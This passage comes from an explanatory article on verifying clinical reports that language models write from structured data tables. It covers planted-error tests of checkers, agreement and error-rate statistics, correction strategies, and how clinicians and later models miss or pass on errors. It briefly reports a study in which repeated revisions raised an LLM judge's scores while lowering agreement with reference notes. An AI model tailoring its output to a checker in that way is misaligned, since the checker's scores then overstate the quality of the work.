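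The researchers also counted different things. Awan and Raza looked for invented drugs, trials, clinical values and insurer policies, and for wrong diagnosis codes. Their list did not include billing codes for procedures, which appeared in 45 of the 135 letters even though the cases as described had no field for them. The models presumably supplied these codes from memory. The codes may well be correct, but a checker that accepts only what is in the source table would flag all 45 letters.

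The specialist who read the recording reports seems to have been lenient. Wang and colleagues describe the six additions as mostly mild. One was the phrase "no abnormalities in respiratory function", which normal breath sounds at one spot can't justify. At least three of the seven sample reports in their appendix, which they present as plain restatements, also contain findings that are not in the labels, including the boy's clear chest. The true rate may be well above 12% by a strict definition.

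None of the three figures can be applied to reports on brain volumes, and each has a wide margin of error because so few texts were read closely.

### Additions that people disagree about

#### Harmless elaboration

Some additions hardly change the meaning. "Intravenous infusion" is a reasonable paraphrase of "intravenous fluid replacement", and a checker that rejects it wastes a reviewer's time. People also learn to dismiss alarms when they see too many like this. By this reasoning, the six reports with mild additions were good enough, especially since they served only as training data.

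"Bilaterally" looks just as harmless, but it means that someone listened to both lungs. The checker should flag extra words that describe an observation the table doesn't record, however likely they are to be true, but it can pass words that only rephrase a recorded observation.

#### General medical knowledge

Williams's example of an unsupported claim is a statement of a drug's mechanism of action that isn't in the trial record. Other researchers would call this useful background. A clinic that wants background in its reports, such as the hippocampus's importance for memory, can write and approve the sentences once and have code insert them unchanged.

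The position of background statements in the report still matters. "Hippocampal volume loss is common in early Alzheimer's disease" is correct general knowledge, but it reads as a diagnosis when it directly follows the example patient's volumes. The paragraph then misleads even though every claim in it passes the check. Putting background in a separate part of the report reduces this risk.

A model can also turn general knowledge into a statement about the patient. Ye and colleagues grade long-term use of metformin as weak support for "the patient has diabetes". A doctor reading the notes might well infer diabetes too, but doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, and a report that states the diagnosis as a fact hides that it was inferred. If the table lists metformin but no diagnosis, the report should name the drug without adding one.

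#### Standard phrases

Radiologists often end a report with "no acute abnormality". Readers look for the phrase, and a doctor may phone the clinic if it is missing. A model trained on radiology reports will tend to add it. BTReport's remark about open cisterns apparently arose in the same way.

Radiologists write the phrase when they have looked for bleeding, a fresh stroke, swelling and other urgent problems and found none. The example patient's table gives the volumes of her two hippocampi, which a small bleed elsewhere in the brain would barely change. The phrase is therefore an invented and potentially dangerous finding in her report.

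If a radiologist has read the scan, the clinic can add a row to the table with their exact conclusion, name and date, and the report can quote it. Otherwise, the clinic can put a standard sentence in the same place: "This report covers only the measurements listed above and does not include a radiologist's reading of the scan."

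## Testing the checks and estimating how often reports are wrong

A clinic that has built a checker for its reports still doesn't know how many errors the checker misses. Having clinicians read real reports is the most relevant test, but it is slow. If 2% of claims are unsupported and each report contains twelve claims, they must read more than 400 reports to find 100 unsupported claims.

To test the checker, the clinic plants known errors in correct reports and measures how well the checker finds each type. Two clinicians also label the errors in a separate sample of real reports. The clinic uses these labels to estimate how often each type occurs and to see whether the results for planted errors also hold for real ones.

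### Planting known errors

The test requires correct reports, which can be hard to get. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. They audited 98 reference notes from two public datasets and found that every note disagreed with its transcript on at least one important point. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) treated unaltered hospital reports as correct. If some of those reports contained errors, the evaluation would have counted each one that a detector flagged as a false alarm.

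A short source table makes this step much easier, because two people can compare every sentence with 16 rows. The clinic should use reports that its own model wrote and people then corrected, rather than template sentences, which would be easier for the checker to process than the prose in real reports.

Someone then copies each report and plants one error in the copy. For the example patient, the changes could be these:

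| Error type | Correct report | Copy with planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | "3.10 mL at the first visit" | "2.95 mL at the first visit" |
| Reversed change | "Her MMSE score fell by two points" | "Her MMSE score rose by two points" |
| Reinterpretation | "below the clinic's expected range" | "markedly atrophied" |
| Invented finding | No statement about strokes | "There was no sign of a previous stroke" |
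| Omission | "The CDR global score was 0.5 at both visits" | Sentence deleted |

Each planted error needs checking too. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-4.1 plant errors and regenerate any that failed an automatic check, but an expert still found 6 of 100 altered cases implausible. The clinician in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) asked sensible questions about 100 report pairs, including whether the error was plausible and in the right category, whether its severity label was right, and whether the report read naturally.

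The checker then reads both versions of every report. Two rates describe its performance on each error type:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{planted errors found}}{\text{all planted errors}}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct claims passed}}{\text{all correct claims}}$$

The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. An error should count as found only if the checker flags the planted claim, not some other sentence in the same report. An omission leaves no claim to flag, so the checker has to identify the missing row, and a false alarm means flagging a row as missing when the report includes it.

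Measuring only sensitivity can make a useless change look like an improvement. Fox and colleagues added a completeness check to one judge's instructions and tested the judge on clinical texts that physicians had labelled. It flagged 96.8% of faulty texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of error-free texts, up from 52.8%. The judge flagged more texts overall but was no better at telling faulty texts from error-free ones.

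An overall score can also hide a type of error that the checker hardly detects. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a planted error. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs, depending on the design, when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The judges ran with reasoning switched off to keep costs realistic.

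Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. That detection rate is still poor, but a clinic with a source table has an advantage because it already has a list of required cells.

Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of the checker's sensitivity. If the checker finds 18 of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 70 to 97%. If it finds 90 of 100, the range is 83 to 94%. A clinic that wants separate results for five error types therefore needs several hundred altered reports.

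### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A planted error usually changes one detail and leaves the rest of the report as it was. If someone changes "fell" to "rose" in "Her MMSE score fell from 27 to 25", the numbers reveal the error. But when a model makes its own mistake, the text that follows often agrees with it, as Yang and colleagues noticed with miscopied values. Planted errors may also not test for mistakes that the judge and the writing model both tend to make.

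The mix of errors can also differ, as it apparently did in Ye and colleagues' test. Suppose a checker finds 95% of value errors but only 60% of invented findings. Its sensitivity is about 78% on a test with equal numbers of both, but about 64% on natural errors if nine in ten of them are invented findings.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers and suggests weighting the results by how often each type of error occurs naturally. Nobody knows those frequencies for research papers, but a clinic can estimate them from its own labelled reports.

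Direct comparisons mostly support the concern that checks do worse on natural errors than on planted ones. The best of the eight judge designs in Fox and colleagues' study ranked 94% of pairs correctly when the errors were additions and alterations planted by the researchers, but 83% for the errors in the physician-labelled texts. Part of that gap may come from the task, since those texts had no transcript to compare with. When the researchers tried their judges on 261 real notes from commercial products, none of the alarm thresholds from the planted test worked. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found that detectors that did well on errors induced by removing facts from the source conversation did not reliably do well on natural errors.

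*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) provides a counterexample, in which three detectors scored about the same on model-generated errors in data tables as on real ones. But finding faulty cells in a table is quite different from finding a false sentence in fluent prose. Until a clinic has found enough natural errors to compare, it should treat its checks' sensitivity to planted errors as a probable upper limit on their sensitivity to natural ones.

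### Labelling real reports

The second part of the test needs a random sample of all the model's reports, including those the checker passed. Clinicians who read only the flagged reports can count false alarms but not the errors the checker missed.

Two clinicians label every claim by comparing it with the source table, and look for required cells that the report omits, without seeing each other's labels or the checker's. They should mark the exact words that are wrong, as in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), so that the clinic can later see whether the checker flagged the right words. They then discuss their disagreements, and a third person settles any that remain. The clinic should keep the original labels, because the final ones don't show how often the two clinicians disagreed.

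The clinicians also need written rules. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a reasonable medical inference is not a fabrication and criticises studies that leave no room for inference. Under the definitions used here, "early Alzheimer's disease" is a reinterpretation of the example patient's table, even if it is reasonable. Without that rule, one clinician might accept the phrase and the other reject it, so the measured error rate would depend on who read the report.

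Rules also seem to help models agree on severity. In a test by Fox and colleagues, two models graded the importance of the same facts and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). In a second test, with a written grading guide, kappa was 0.66, though that test also used a different pair of models and different facts.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

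$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each clinician labels 20 of 1,000 claims as unsupported, but only 10 of these are the same claims. They agree on 980 claims, or 98%. They would be expected to agree on 96.08% by chance, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. The observed agreement is high because both clinicians accepted 970 of the claims. They agreed on only 10 of the 30 claims that either of them labeled unsupported.

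Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so values from different tasks aren't directly comparable. The raters in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* reached a kappa of 0.906 when they checked model answers for hallucinations. Of the 1,876 answers, 685 (more than a third) contained a hallucination, a far higher share than a clinic would expect among the claims in its reports.

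#### The MeditronFO audit

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate a large set of medical questions and answers for training other models. In a small audit, they compared one clinician with two LLM judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, on the same 60 items from an early version of the set.

| Problem | Flagged by the clinician | Of these, found by Gemini | Of these, found by Gemma |
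|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Each judge found one of the four hallucinations. The published kappas imply that Gemini also flagged about three items in which the clinician saw no hallucination, and Gemma about seven. A broader screen based on the judges' quality ratings did better at finding bad items. Using Gemini's ratings, it caught nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, but also flagged 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. Using Gemma's ratings, it caught eight of the rejected items and flagged 11 of the accepted ones.

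These were synthetic training items, not reports written from a table, so the judges had no source table to compare them with. Finding one out of four is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 5 to 70%. The clinician worked alone, and some of the disagreements may have been the clinician's mistakes. We can't predict from the audit how well a judge would do on brain reports, but it is a good reason to measure that before relying on a judge.

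### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a good checker raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, of which 2% are unsupported, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 18 of the 20 unsupported claims, but also 49 of the 980 supported ones. That error rate is realistic for clinical text. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in model-written notes contained hallucinations.

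| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 18 of the 20 unsupported claims, but it also flags 49 supported ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. If false alarms are independent and each report has twelve claims, 46% of correct reports will have at least one false alarm.

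Improving the specificity helps most here. Raising it to 99% would cut false alarms from 49 to about 10, and 65% of alarms would then be correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch the two errors the check now misses but would not reduce the false alarms.

#### From alarms to an error rate

The checker flagged 6.7% of the claims, more than three times the true error rate. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, recovers the true rate:

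$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.067 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

The estimate is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If the clinic had measured the specificity as 97% instead of 95%, the formula would give an error rate of 4.3%, and at 93% it would give a negative rate. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 correct claims, and more if many come from the same reports.

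*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. In one of its examples, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited text for the judge to grade, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples. A ten-point interval would be of little use for an error rate near 2%.

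*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction works badly for weak judges because its denominator gets close to zero. For hallucinations in the MeditronFO audit, Gemini's sensitivity was 25% and its specificity about 95%, so the denominator is about 0.20 (0.25 + 0.95 − 1). This makes any error in the numerator about five times larger.

If natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, the sensitivity measured on planted errors will be too high and the corrected error rate too low. A clinic that compares two report-writing models also needs labelled reports from both, since the checker may be more accurate on one model's prose than on the other's.

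### How many reports are enough

A sample without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true share of faulty reports is $r$, the chance of finding none in $n$ reports is $(1 - r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for $r$:

$$r_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Reports read, none faulty | Highest plausible share of faulty reports |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
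| 50 | 5.8% |
| 135 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding no confirmed invention in 135 insurance letters is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 2.2%, even if the reviewers missed nothing. At that rate, a clinic that writes 5,000 reports a year would produce about 110 faulty ones. Published limits vary slightly with the method. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) gives an upper limit of 2.67% for no false alarms in 140 images, because it uses a two-sided interval.

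When a sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives both limits:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Of the 50 reports on heart, lung and cough recordings, 6 were faulty, which gives a rate of 12% and an interval of roughly 6 to 24%. A clinic might accept a 6% error rate for some purposes but would be unlikely to accept 24%, and 50 reports are too few to rule out either.

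#### Counting reports instead of values

Suppose a clinic checks 50 reports with 40 values each and finds no errors. The safer calculation enters the number of reports in the formula, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% of reports containing an error. Entering the 2,000 values instead would give an upper limit of 0.15% of values, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a single swapped column can make ten values in a report wrong at once. The limit for reports is also more useful to a doctor, who receives whole reports.

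Reports can also be related to one another. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, examined 565 notes by three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. All the notes came from the same 142 consultations, so one confusing conversation could cause failures in several notes. Alshamlan reports that a classifier gave a stable answer in 39 of 40 tests with altered images, but points out that the tests used only ten original images.

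If a patient has more than one report in the sample, the clinic should calculate the interval by resampling whole patients. A program randomly draws as many patients as the original sample had, with repeats allowed, and calculates the error rate from all the reports of the patients drawn. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Fox and colleagues resampled consultations in this way.

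#### Repeating the generation

A model given the same table twice can write one correct report and one faulty one. *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters* scored 50 letters that a language model had written from five invented scenarios, and the scores ranged from 10 to 30 out of 30. Average scores did not differ significantly between the scenarios, so most of the variation apparently came from the model.

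Generating one report per patient gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate if the sample is large, but it doesn't show how much reports for the same patient vary. If the example patient's report contains an error in one of every five runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. A reasonable plan is to generate one report for each of 200 patients and four more for 40 of them, using the same model version and settings that the clinic will use. Each patient should count once in the overall rate, so someone with one faulty report out of five adds 0.2 to the total.

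The number of reports that repeat an error also helps to identify its cause. An error in all five reports probably comes from the table or the prompt, while an error in only one is more likely to come from the model's random choice of words. A checker that uses a language model also needs repeated runs. In Fox and colleagues' study, the judges gave the same note the same verdict across runs 93.2% of the time.

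### Why similarity scores mislead

Researchers often skip this work and compare the generated report with a reference report written by someone else. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. A score close to 1 looks very good.

Alshamlan trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 487 cases to write short conclusions from structured findings about brain tumours. Its average BERTScore on 141 test cases was 0.9513. Alshamlan warns that this score supports no conclusion about quality because the study had no comparator, such as an untrained model or a fixed template. In an earlier study, a much larger model trained on 21,152 real hospital reports scored only 0.8054. The high score of Alshamlan's model probably reflects how predictable the texts were, since the inputs followed a template and the reference conclusions came from the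 same annotations as the inputs.

The same model sometimes gave tumour sizes in millimetres or centimetres when its input contained only pixels. These invented measurements look just like real ones. Nobody counted them, so the study has a similarity score but no error rate.

Such scores can change very little when errors are planted in a report. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a model add errors to chest CT reports and compared the altered reports with the originals. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 when a report contained multiple errors. GREEN, a score from a model trained to count errors in radiology reports, fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with multiple errors. GREEN also agreed best with clinicians on 175 reports that the metrics had rated inconsistently. The planted errors mainly swapped left and right or reported absent findings as present,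 and nobody independently verified them.

A change that makes reports more similar to reference texts can even make them less faithful. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) tested small, older models on describing selected cells from general tables. Adding worked examples to the prompt of one model, LLaDA, raised its BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, from 11.3 to 22.0. But an entailment model's score for how well the table supported the text fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The examples apparently taught LLaDA to write more like the references. The summaries of home monitoring in dementia showed a similar mismatch between standard scores and the events that mattered.

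For comparison, a clinic that still wants a similarity score should also calculate it for a fixed template, another patient's report, and a correct report with one planted error. If another patient's report scores 0.93, a score of 0.95 for the model's report is very little evidence that it is correct.

### What studies of Alzheimer's disease have measured

Few studies of language models in Alzheimer's disease have counted errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 11 studies published between January 2023 and April 2026 that met its criteria. They covered diagnosis, treatment advice, and education for patients and carers. Only two quantified hallucinations or errors, and none tested a model in routine clinical use.

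One of the two was the test of MMSE and CDR extraction by Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, in which GPT-4 invented 3 MMSE values and LLaMA-2 invented 27. According to the review, the reference answers were model output that people had corrected, which favours GPT-4. People who start from a model's answer may leave some of its mistakes in place, so clinicians should label reports before they see the checker's results.

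The other study found no fabricated content in 60 answers that ChatGPT-3.5 gave to carers' questions. By the formula for samples without errors, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither had a model write a report from a table.

The review covers more than three years of published research, none of which gives an error rate that a memory clinic could apply to its own reports. However, it left out preprints, which include much of the recent work on checking generated text.

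## Correcting, reviewing and releasing a report

When a check flags a sentence, code can delete it or replace it with one built from the source table, or a model can write the whole report again. If neither approach works, code can print a fixed template or a person can take over. The choice of repair depends mainly on whether the table contains the right answer.

### Which correction suits which error

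| Problem | Correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value error or reversed change | Replace the sentence with a template sentence | The table contains the right values |
| Omission | Add the template sentence for the missing row | The table contains the missing value |
| Wrong category or severity word | Replace it with the permitted words | The clinic's rules give one phrase for each value |
| Unsupported cause, diagnosis or urgency | Delete the statement | No row supports even a milder version |
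| Invented finding | Delete it, and add "not done" if the table has such a row | No correct result exists |
| Errors in several sentences | Print the template for the whole report | Repairing each sentence takes longer |
| Implausible value in the table, or a sentence that fits no row | Send the report to a person | Code can't tell what is wrong |

Replacing only the number is risky, because the sentence may instead name the wrong visit. A template sentence that gives both visits avoids the problem. In free prose, a person should first confirm that the sentence is wrong, because the checker may have misread it.

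Regenerating a report makes sense when the facts are right but the text is badly organised. It is a poor way to fix one number, because the new draft can change correct sentences. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined summaries from a tool built into the records software of seven American hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which describes their preprint, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 regenerated pairs.

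Every correction requires checking the whole report again. Deleting "Amyloid PET was negative" removes an invented finding but creates an omission, because the clinic requires the report to list tests that were not performed. Correcting a volume in one paragraph can also make another paragraph wrong about how that volume changed.

### Correcting the faulty report

The faulty report about the example patient has five sentences. The MMSE sentence can stay. The hippocampus sentence gives the wrong volume and an unsupported severity, so a template sentence replaces all of it. Code replaces the negative PET result with "not done", deletes the diagnosis, and then adds sentences for the CDR and the right hippocampus.

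The first sentence passed the earlier checks, but a careful reviewer would change it too. It calls her "a 74-year-old woman", and by the second visit she was 76. The corrected report ties her age to a date:

> The patient is a woman who was 74 at her first visit, on 4 March 2024. Her second visit was 24 months later, on 4 March 2026. Her MMSE score fell from 27 to 25. The CDR global score was 0.5 at both visits. The left hippocampus measured 3.10 mL (z-score −1.2) at the first visit and 2.95 mL (z-score −1.6) at the second. The right hippocampus measured 3.22 mL at the first visit and 3.12 mL at the second. Amyloid PET was not done at either visit.

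All ten required values now match the table, up from two. The report leaves any conclusion to a clinician.

Only one of the model's sentences was left unchanged, so printing the template at the start would have been quicker. A clinic could set a limit, such as two failed sentences, and discard any model draft that exceeds it.

### Models that check and revise repeatedly

Some systems have a model make the repairs and repeat the cycle of checking and rewriting. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) did this at NHS England in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, to produce invented hospital records for testing other software. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 50 notes for each of 70 imaginary patients from the patient's details and a list of events such as ward rounds. A model then compared each note with those details and rewrote it where necessary.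 Another validator could check the rewritten note.

Poulett and colleagues don't report an error rate before or after validation, so the benefit of the loop is unknown. They warn that fabricated symptoms and test results, wrong timelines and contradictions between notes may remain. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the released version.

Several design choices in this pipeline suit imaginary patients but would be dangerous for real ones. The validator accepts extra clinical detail if it is consistent with the event, so it would accept an invented normal finding. When clinicians noticed that the notes didn't rule out warning symptoms, the team instructed the model to rule them out. The pipeline also adds abbreviations and typing errors after the last validation to make the notes look real. Some of these errors swap neighbouring characters, which could turn an MMSE score of 27 into 72. Any program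 that translates or reformats a real report after the last check could also introduce errors accidentally.

Some errors have to be fixed earlier in the process. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the team drew allergies at random according to national figures and put them in the prompt. A validator that compares notes with the patient's details would presumably have accepted the allergy every time, because it was in those details.

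#### Measured gains from revision

Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, measured the effect of repeated revision. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that they had trained further, wrote structured notes from 250 synthetic doctor-patient conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each note. To pass, a note had to cover at least 90% of the key facts, put information in the right sections and contain no critical unsupported claims. No more than 10% of its claims could be judged possible fabrications. Gemma revised the notes that failed.

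| Drafts allowed | Gemma notes accepted | GPT-4.1 notes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 83.2% | Not tested |

Over five drafts, the number of critical unsupported claims in Gemma's notes fell from 26 to 6. Revision helped the weaker model most but didn't remove every serious error.

When Gemma rewrote a whole note to add a missing fact to one section, it sometimes damaged another, for example by copying the treatment plan into the assessment. Telling it to preserve the good sections didn't work well enough, so Fatehi and colleagues used code to keep every section that had passed and replace only the flagged ones with the new draft's versions. A clinic can do the same with single sentences, though it still has to check that the old and new sentences agree.

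Claude both guided the revisions and decided which notes passed, so the acceptance rate partly measures how well the revisions fitted the notes to Claude's criteria. Gemma revised 183 notes at least once. Claude's completeness score rose for 176 of them, but overlap with an independent reference note fell for 165. Fatehi and colleagues attribute this to the criteria rewarding notes that list every fact, while the reference notes were more selective.

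Repeated attempts also give an error more chances to get past the checker. Suppose an ambiguous row causes the same error in every draft, and an LLM judge catches it 80% of the time. A single draft has a 20% chance of passing. If the system tries up to five drafts and stops at the first that passes, the chance of releasing the error is:

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

This assumes that the judge's misses are independent, but the risk grows with each attempt even if they are somewhat correlated. One regeneration is a sensible limit for a patient's report, with the template as the fallback.

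### Routing by verification result

Fatehi and colleagues also used the checks to decide which model should write each note. Gemma wrote up to three drafts, and if none passed, GPT-4.1 wrote a new note.

Gemma failed on 62 of the 250 conversations, and GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable note for 61 of those. The combined system had 249 notes accepted (99.6%), compared with 246 (98.4%) when GPT-4.1 wrote everything, a difference small enough to be chance. Two of GPT-4.1's four failures occurred because its provider's content filter refused the conversations, which concerned trauma and self-harm. Gemma handled both. A memory clinic should also expect an occasional refusal, which is another reason to have a template ready.

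Including the checks, each note in this study cost $0.204 with routing, compared with $0.117 with GPT-4.1 alone, because Gemma needed more drafts and Claude had to check each one. Checking accounted for 99% of the routed system's cost. The main benefit of routing was that three quarters of the conversations needed no text from an outside company's model, although the transcripts still went to Claude for checking.

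Claude accepted 99.6% of the notes, but no clinician confirmed that they were correct. By Claude's count, an average of 1.3% of the claims in Gemma's accepted notes were possible fabrications. A note with 40 claims could pass with four possible fabrications if Claude considered none of them critical. That threshold is too loose for a report on measurements, where a single swapped volume can mislead a doctor, so the clinic should require zero known errors in the values.

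A clinic that has the source table can replace a sentence that fails a value check with a template sentence, without using a stronger model. Clinicians' time is better spent on disputed interpretations and on values that look wrong in the table itself.

### What clinicians catch and miss

Hospitals usually treat a clinician's signature as the final safeguard. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint that tested this safeguard in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned children to receive discharge papers that were either built from standard templates or drafted by an open model and reviewed by a clinician. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts.

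The clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). Both samples are small, but the 95% intervals, 61 to 93% and 13 to 48%, don't overlap. An added claim probably stands out to someone who has just seen the child. A wrong expansion replaces a familiar abbreviation with a plausible phrase, so the reader has to check the original notes to notice the error.

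*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a tool for primary care in Africa, reports that the tool read "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Of the tool's 50 responses with hallucinated content, 14 involved misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded acronyms. If every name is written out in the source table, as in the example patient's table, the model doesn't have to expand acronyms.

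A misplaced brain volume may be just as hard for a reviewer to notice, since 2.95 mL looks as normal as 3.10 mL. The trial didn't test this possibility, but it is a good reason to have code check the values before a clinician reads the report.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how thorough a review was. The clinicians in the trial edited 48 of the 58 drafts and still missed most of the wrong expansions. None of the final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential, but with 58 drafts the true rate of such records could still be about 5%.

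Polished text may also discourage checking. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested a summary tool at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in 100 admissions, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries.

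Review can even remove correct information. In a Korean study reported in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians worked on notes for 50 cases. For completeness, the model's drafts scored 4.34 out of 5, the physician-edited versions scored 4.23, and notes written entirely by hand scored 4.03, so the drafts still helped. The program should check for omissions again after the clinician has finished editing.

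#### Comparing with reports that people write

Clinicians also make mistakes in their reports, so perfection isn't the only reasonable standard. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies of reports generated from medical images or findings. One of the largest compared chest X-ray reports by AI and by radiologists, with 8,580 ratings for each.

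| Share of ratings | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Report acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Finding missed | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| False finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The AI reports did slightly worse on all three measures. Several readers rated the same reports, so the ratings aren't independent. The models also had to interpret an image, which is harder than reporting values from a table, so the rates don't apply to a memory clinic's reports.

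Huang and colleagues judged 86 of the 101 studies to be at high or serious risk of bias, and none to be at low risk. All 68 technical studies had a high or serious risk of bias in how they handled failed reports. If researchers leave out unusable drafts, the remaining drafts look better than those a clinic would receive.

#### The time that review takes

Evidence on whether AI assistance saves time is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a brain MRI study in which it cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. In a 2024 study of drafted radiology conclusions, editing a model's draft took 18.29 seconds, compared with 12.20 for the radiologists' baseline, and reviewers changed more words (12.32 compared with 5.74). In the Korean study, the median time to write a note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. A Stanford pilot with 11 hospital doctors, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, found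 only modest time savings but a possible reduction in burnout.

If a clinician needs five seconds to find and compare each value, a 40-value report takes more than three minutes. A clinic that expects to save a minute per report is therefore probably assuming that most values will go unchecked by a person.

Before the reviewer reads a report, code can check its values against the table and flag sentences that may be wrong. The reviewer then sees each flagged sentence beside the matching table row, and can concentrate on those sentences and on whether the report as a whole gives the right impression. To measure what reviewers miss, the clinic can occasionally add a report with a planted error to the review queue and withdraw it before release.

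### How errors reach later readers

A released report becomes part of the patient's record, where another model may read it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the effect of this using data from 300 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a dataset that predates language models in hospitals.

In one experiment, a model made two copies of each patient's record. It rephrased a passage in both copies, and in one it also added a diagnosis that the record didn't contain, worded as an open possibility. Another model then wrote a hospital summary from each copy. Gemma 4 26B, the main model tested, included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across six models, the rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5 to 23.9% for unrelated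 ones.

The two models with the most accurate summaries of the original records passed on the most added diagnoses. This makes sense, because a model that summarises a record well will include what the record contains. The models kept the hedges almost every time, as instructed. Their summaries were faithful to a source that was wrong, so checking them against it would not have caught the errors. Similarity scores and a judge's quality ratings hardly changed either.

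A clinician examined 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported, so some of the measured spread may be harmless. Seven of the 14 had carried over into the later summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

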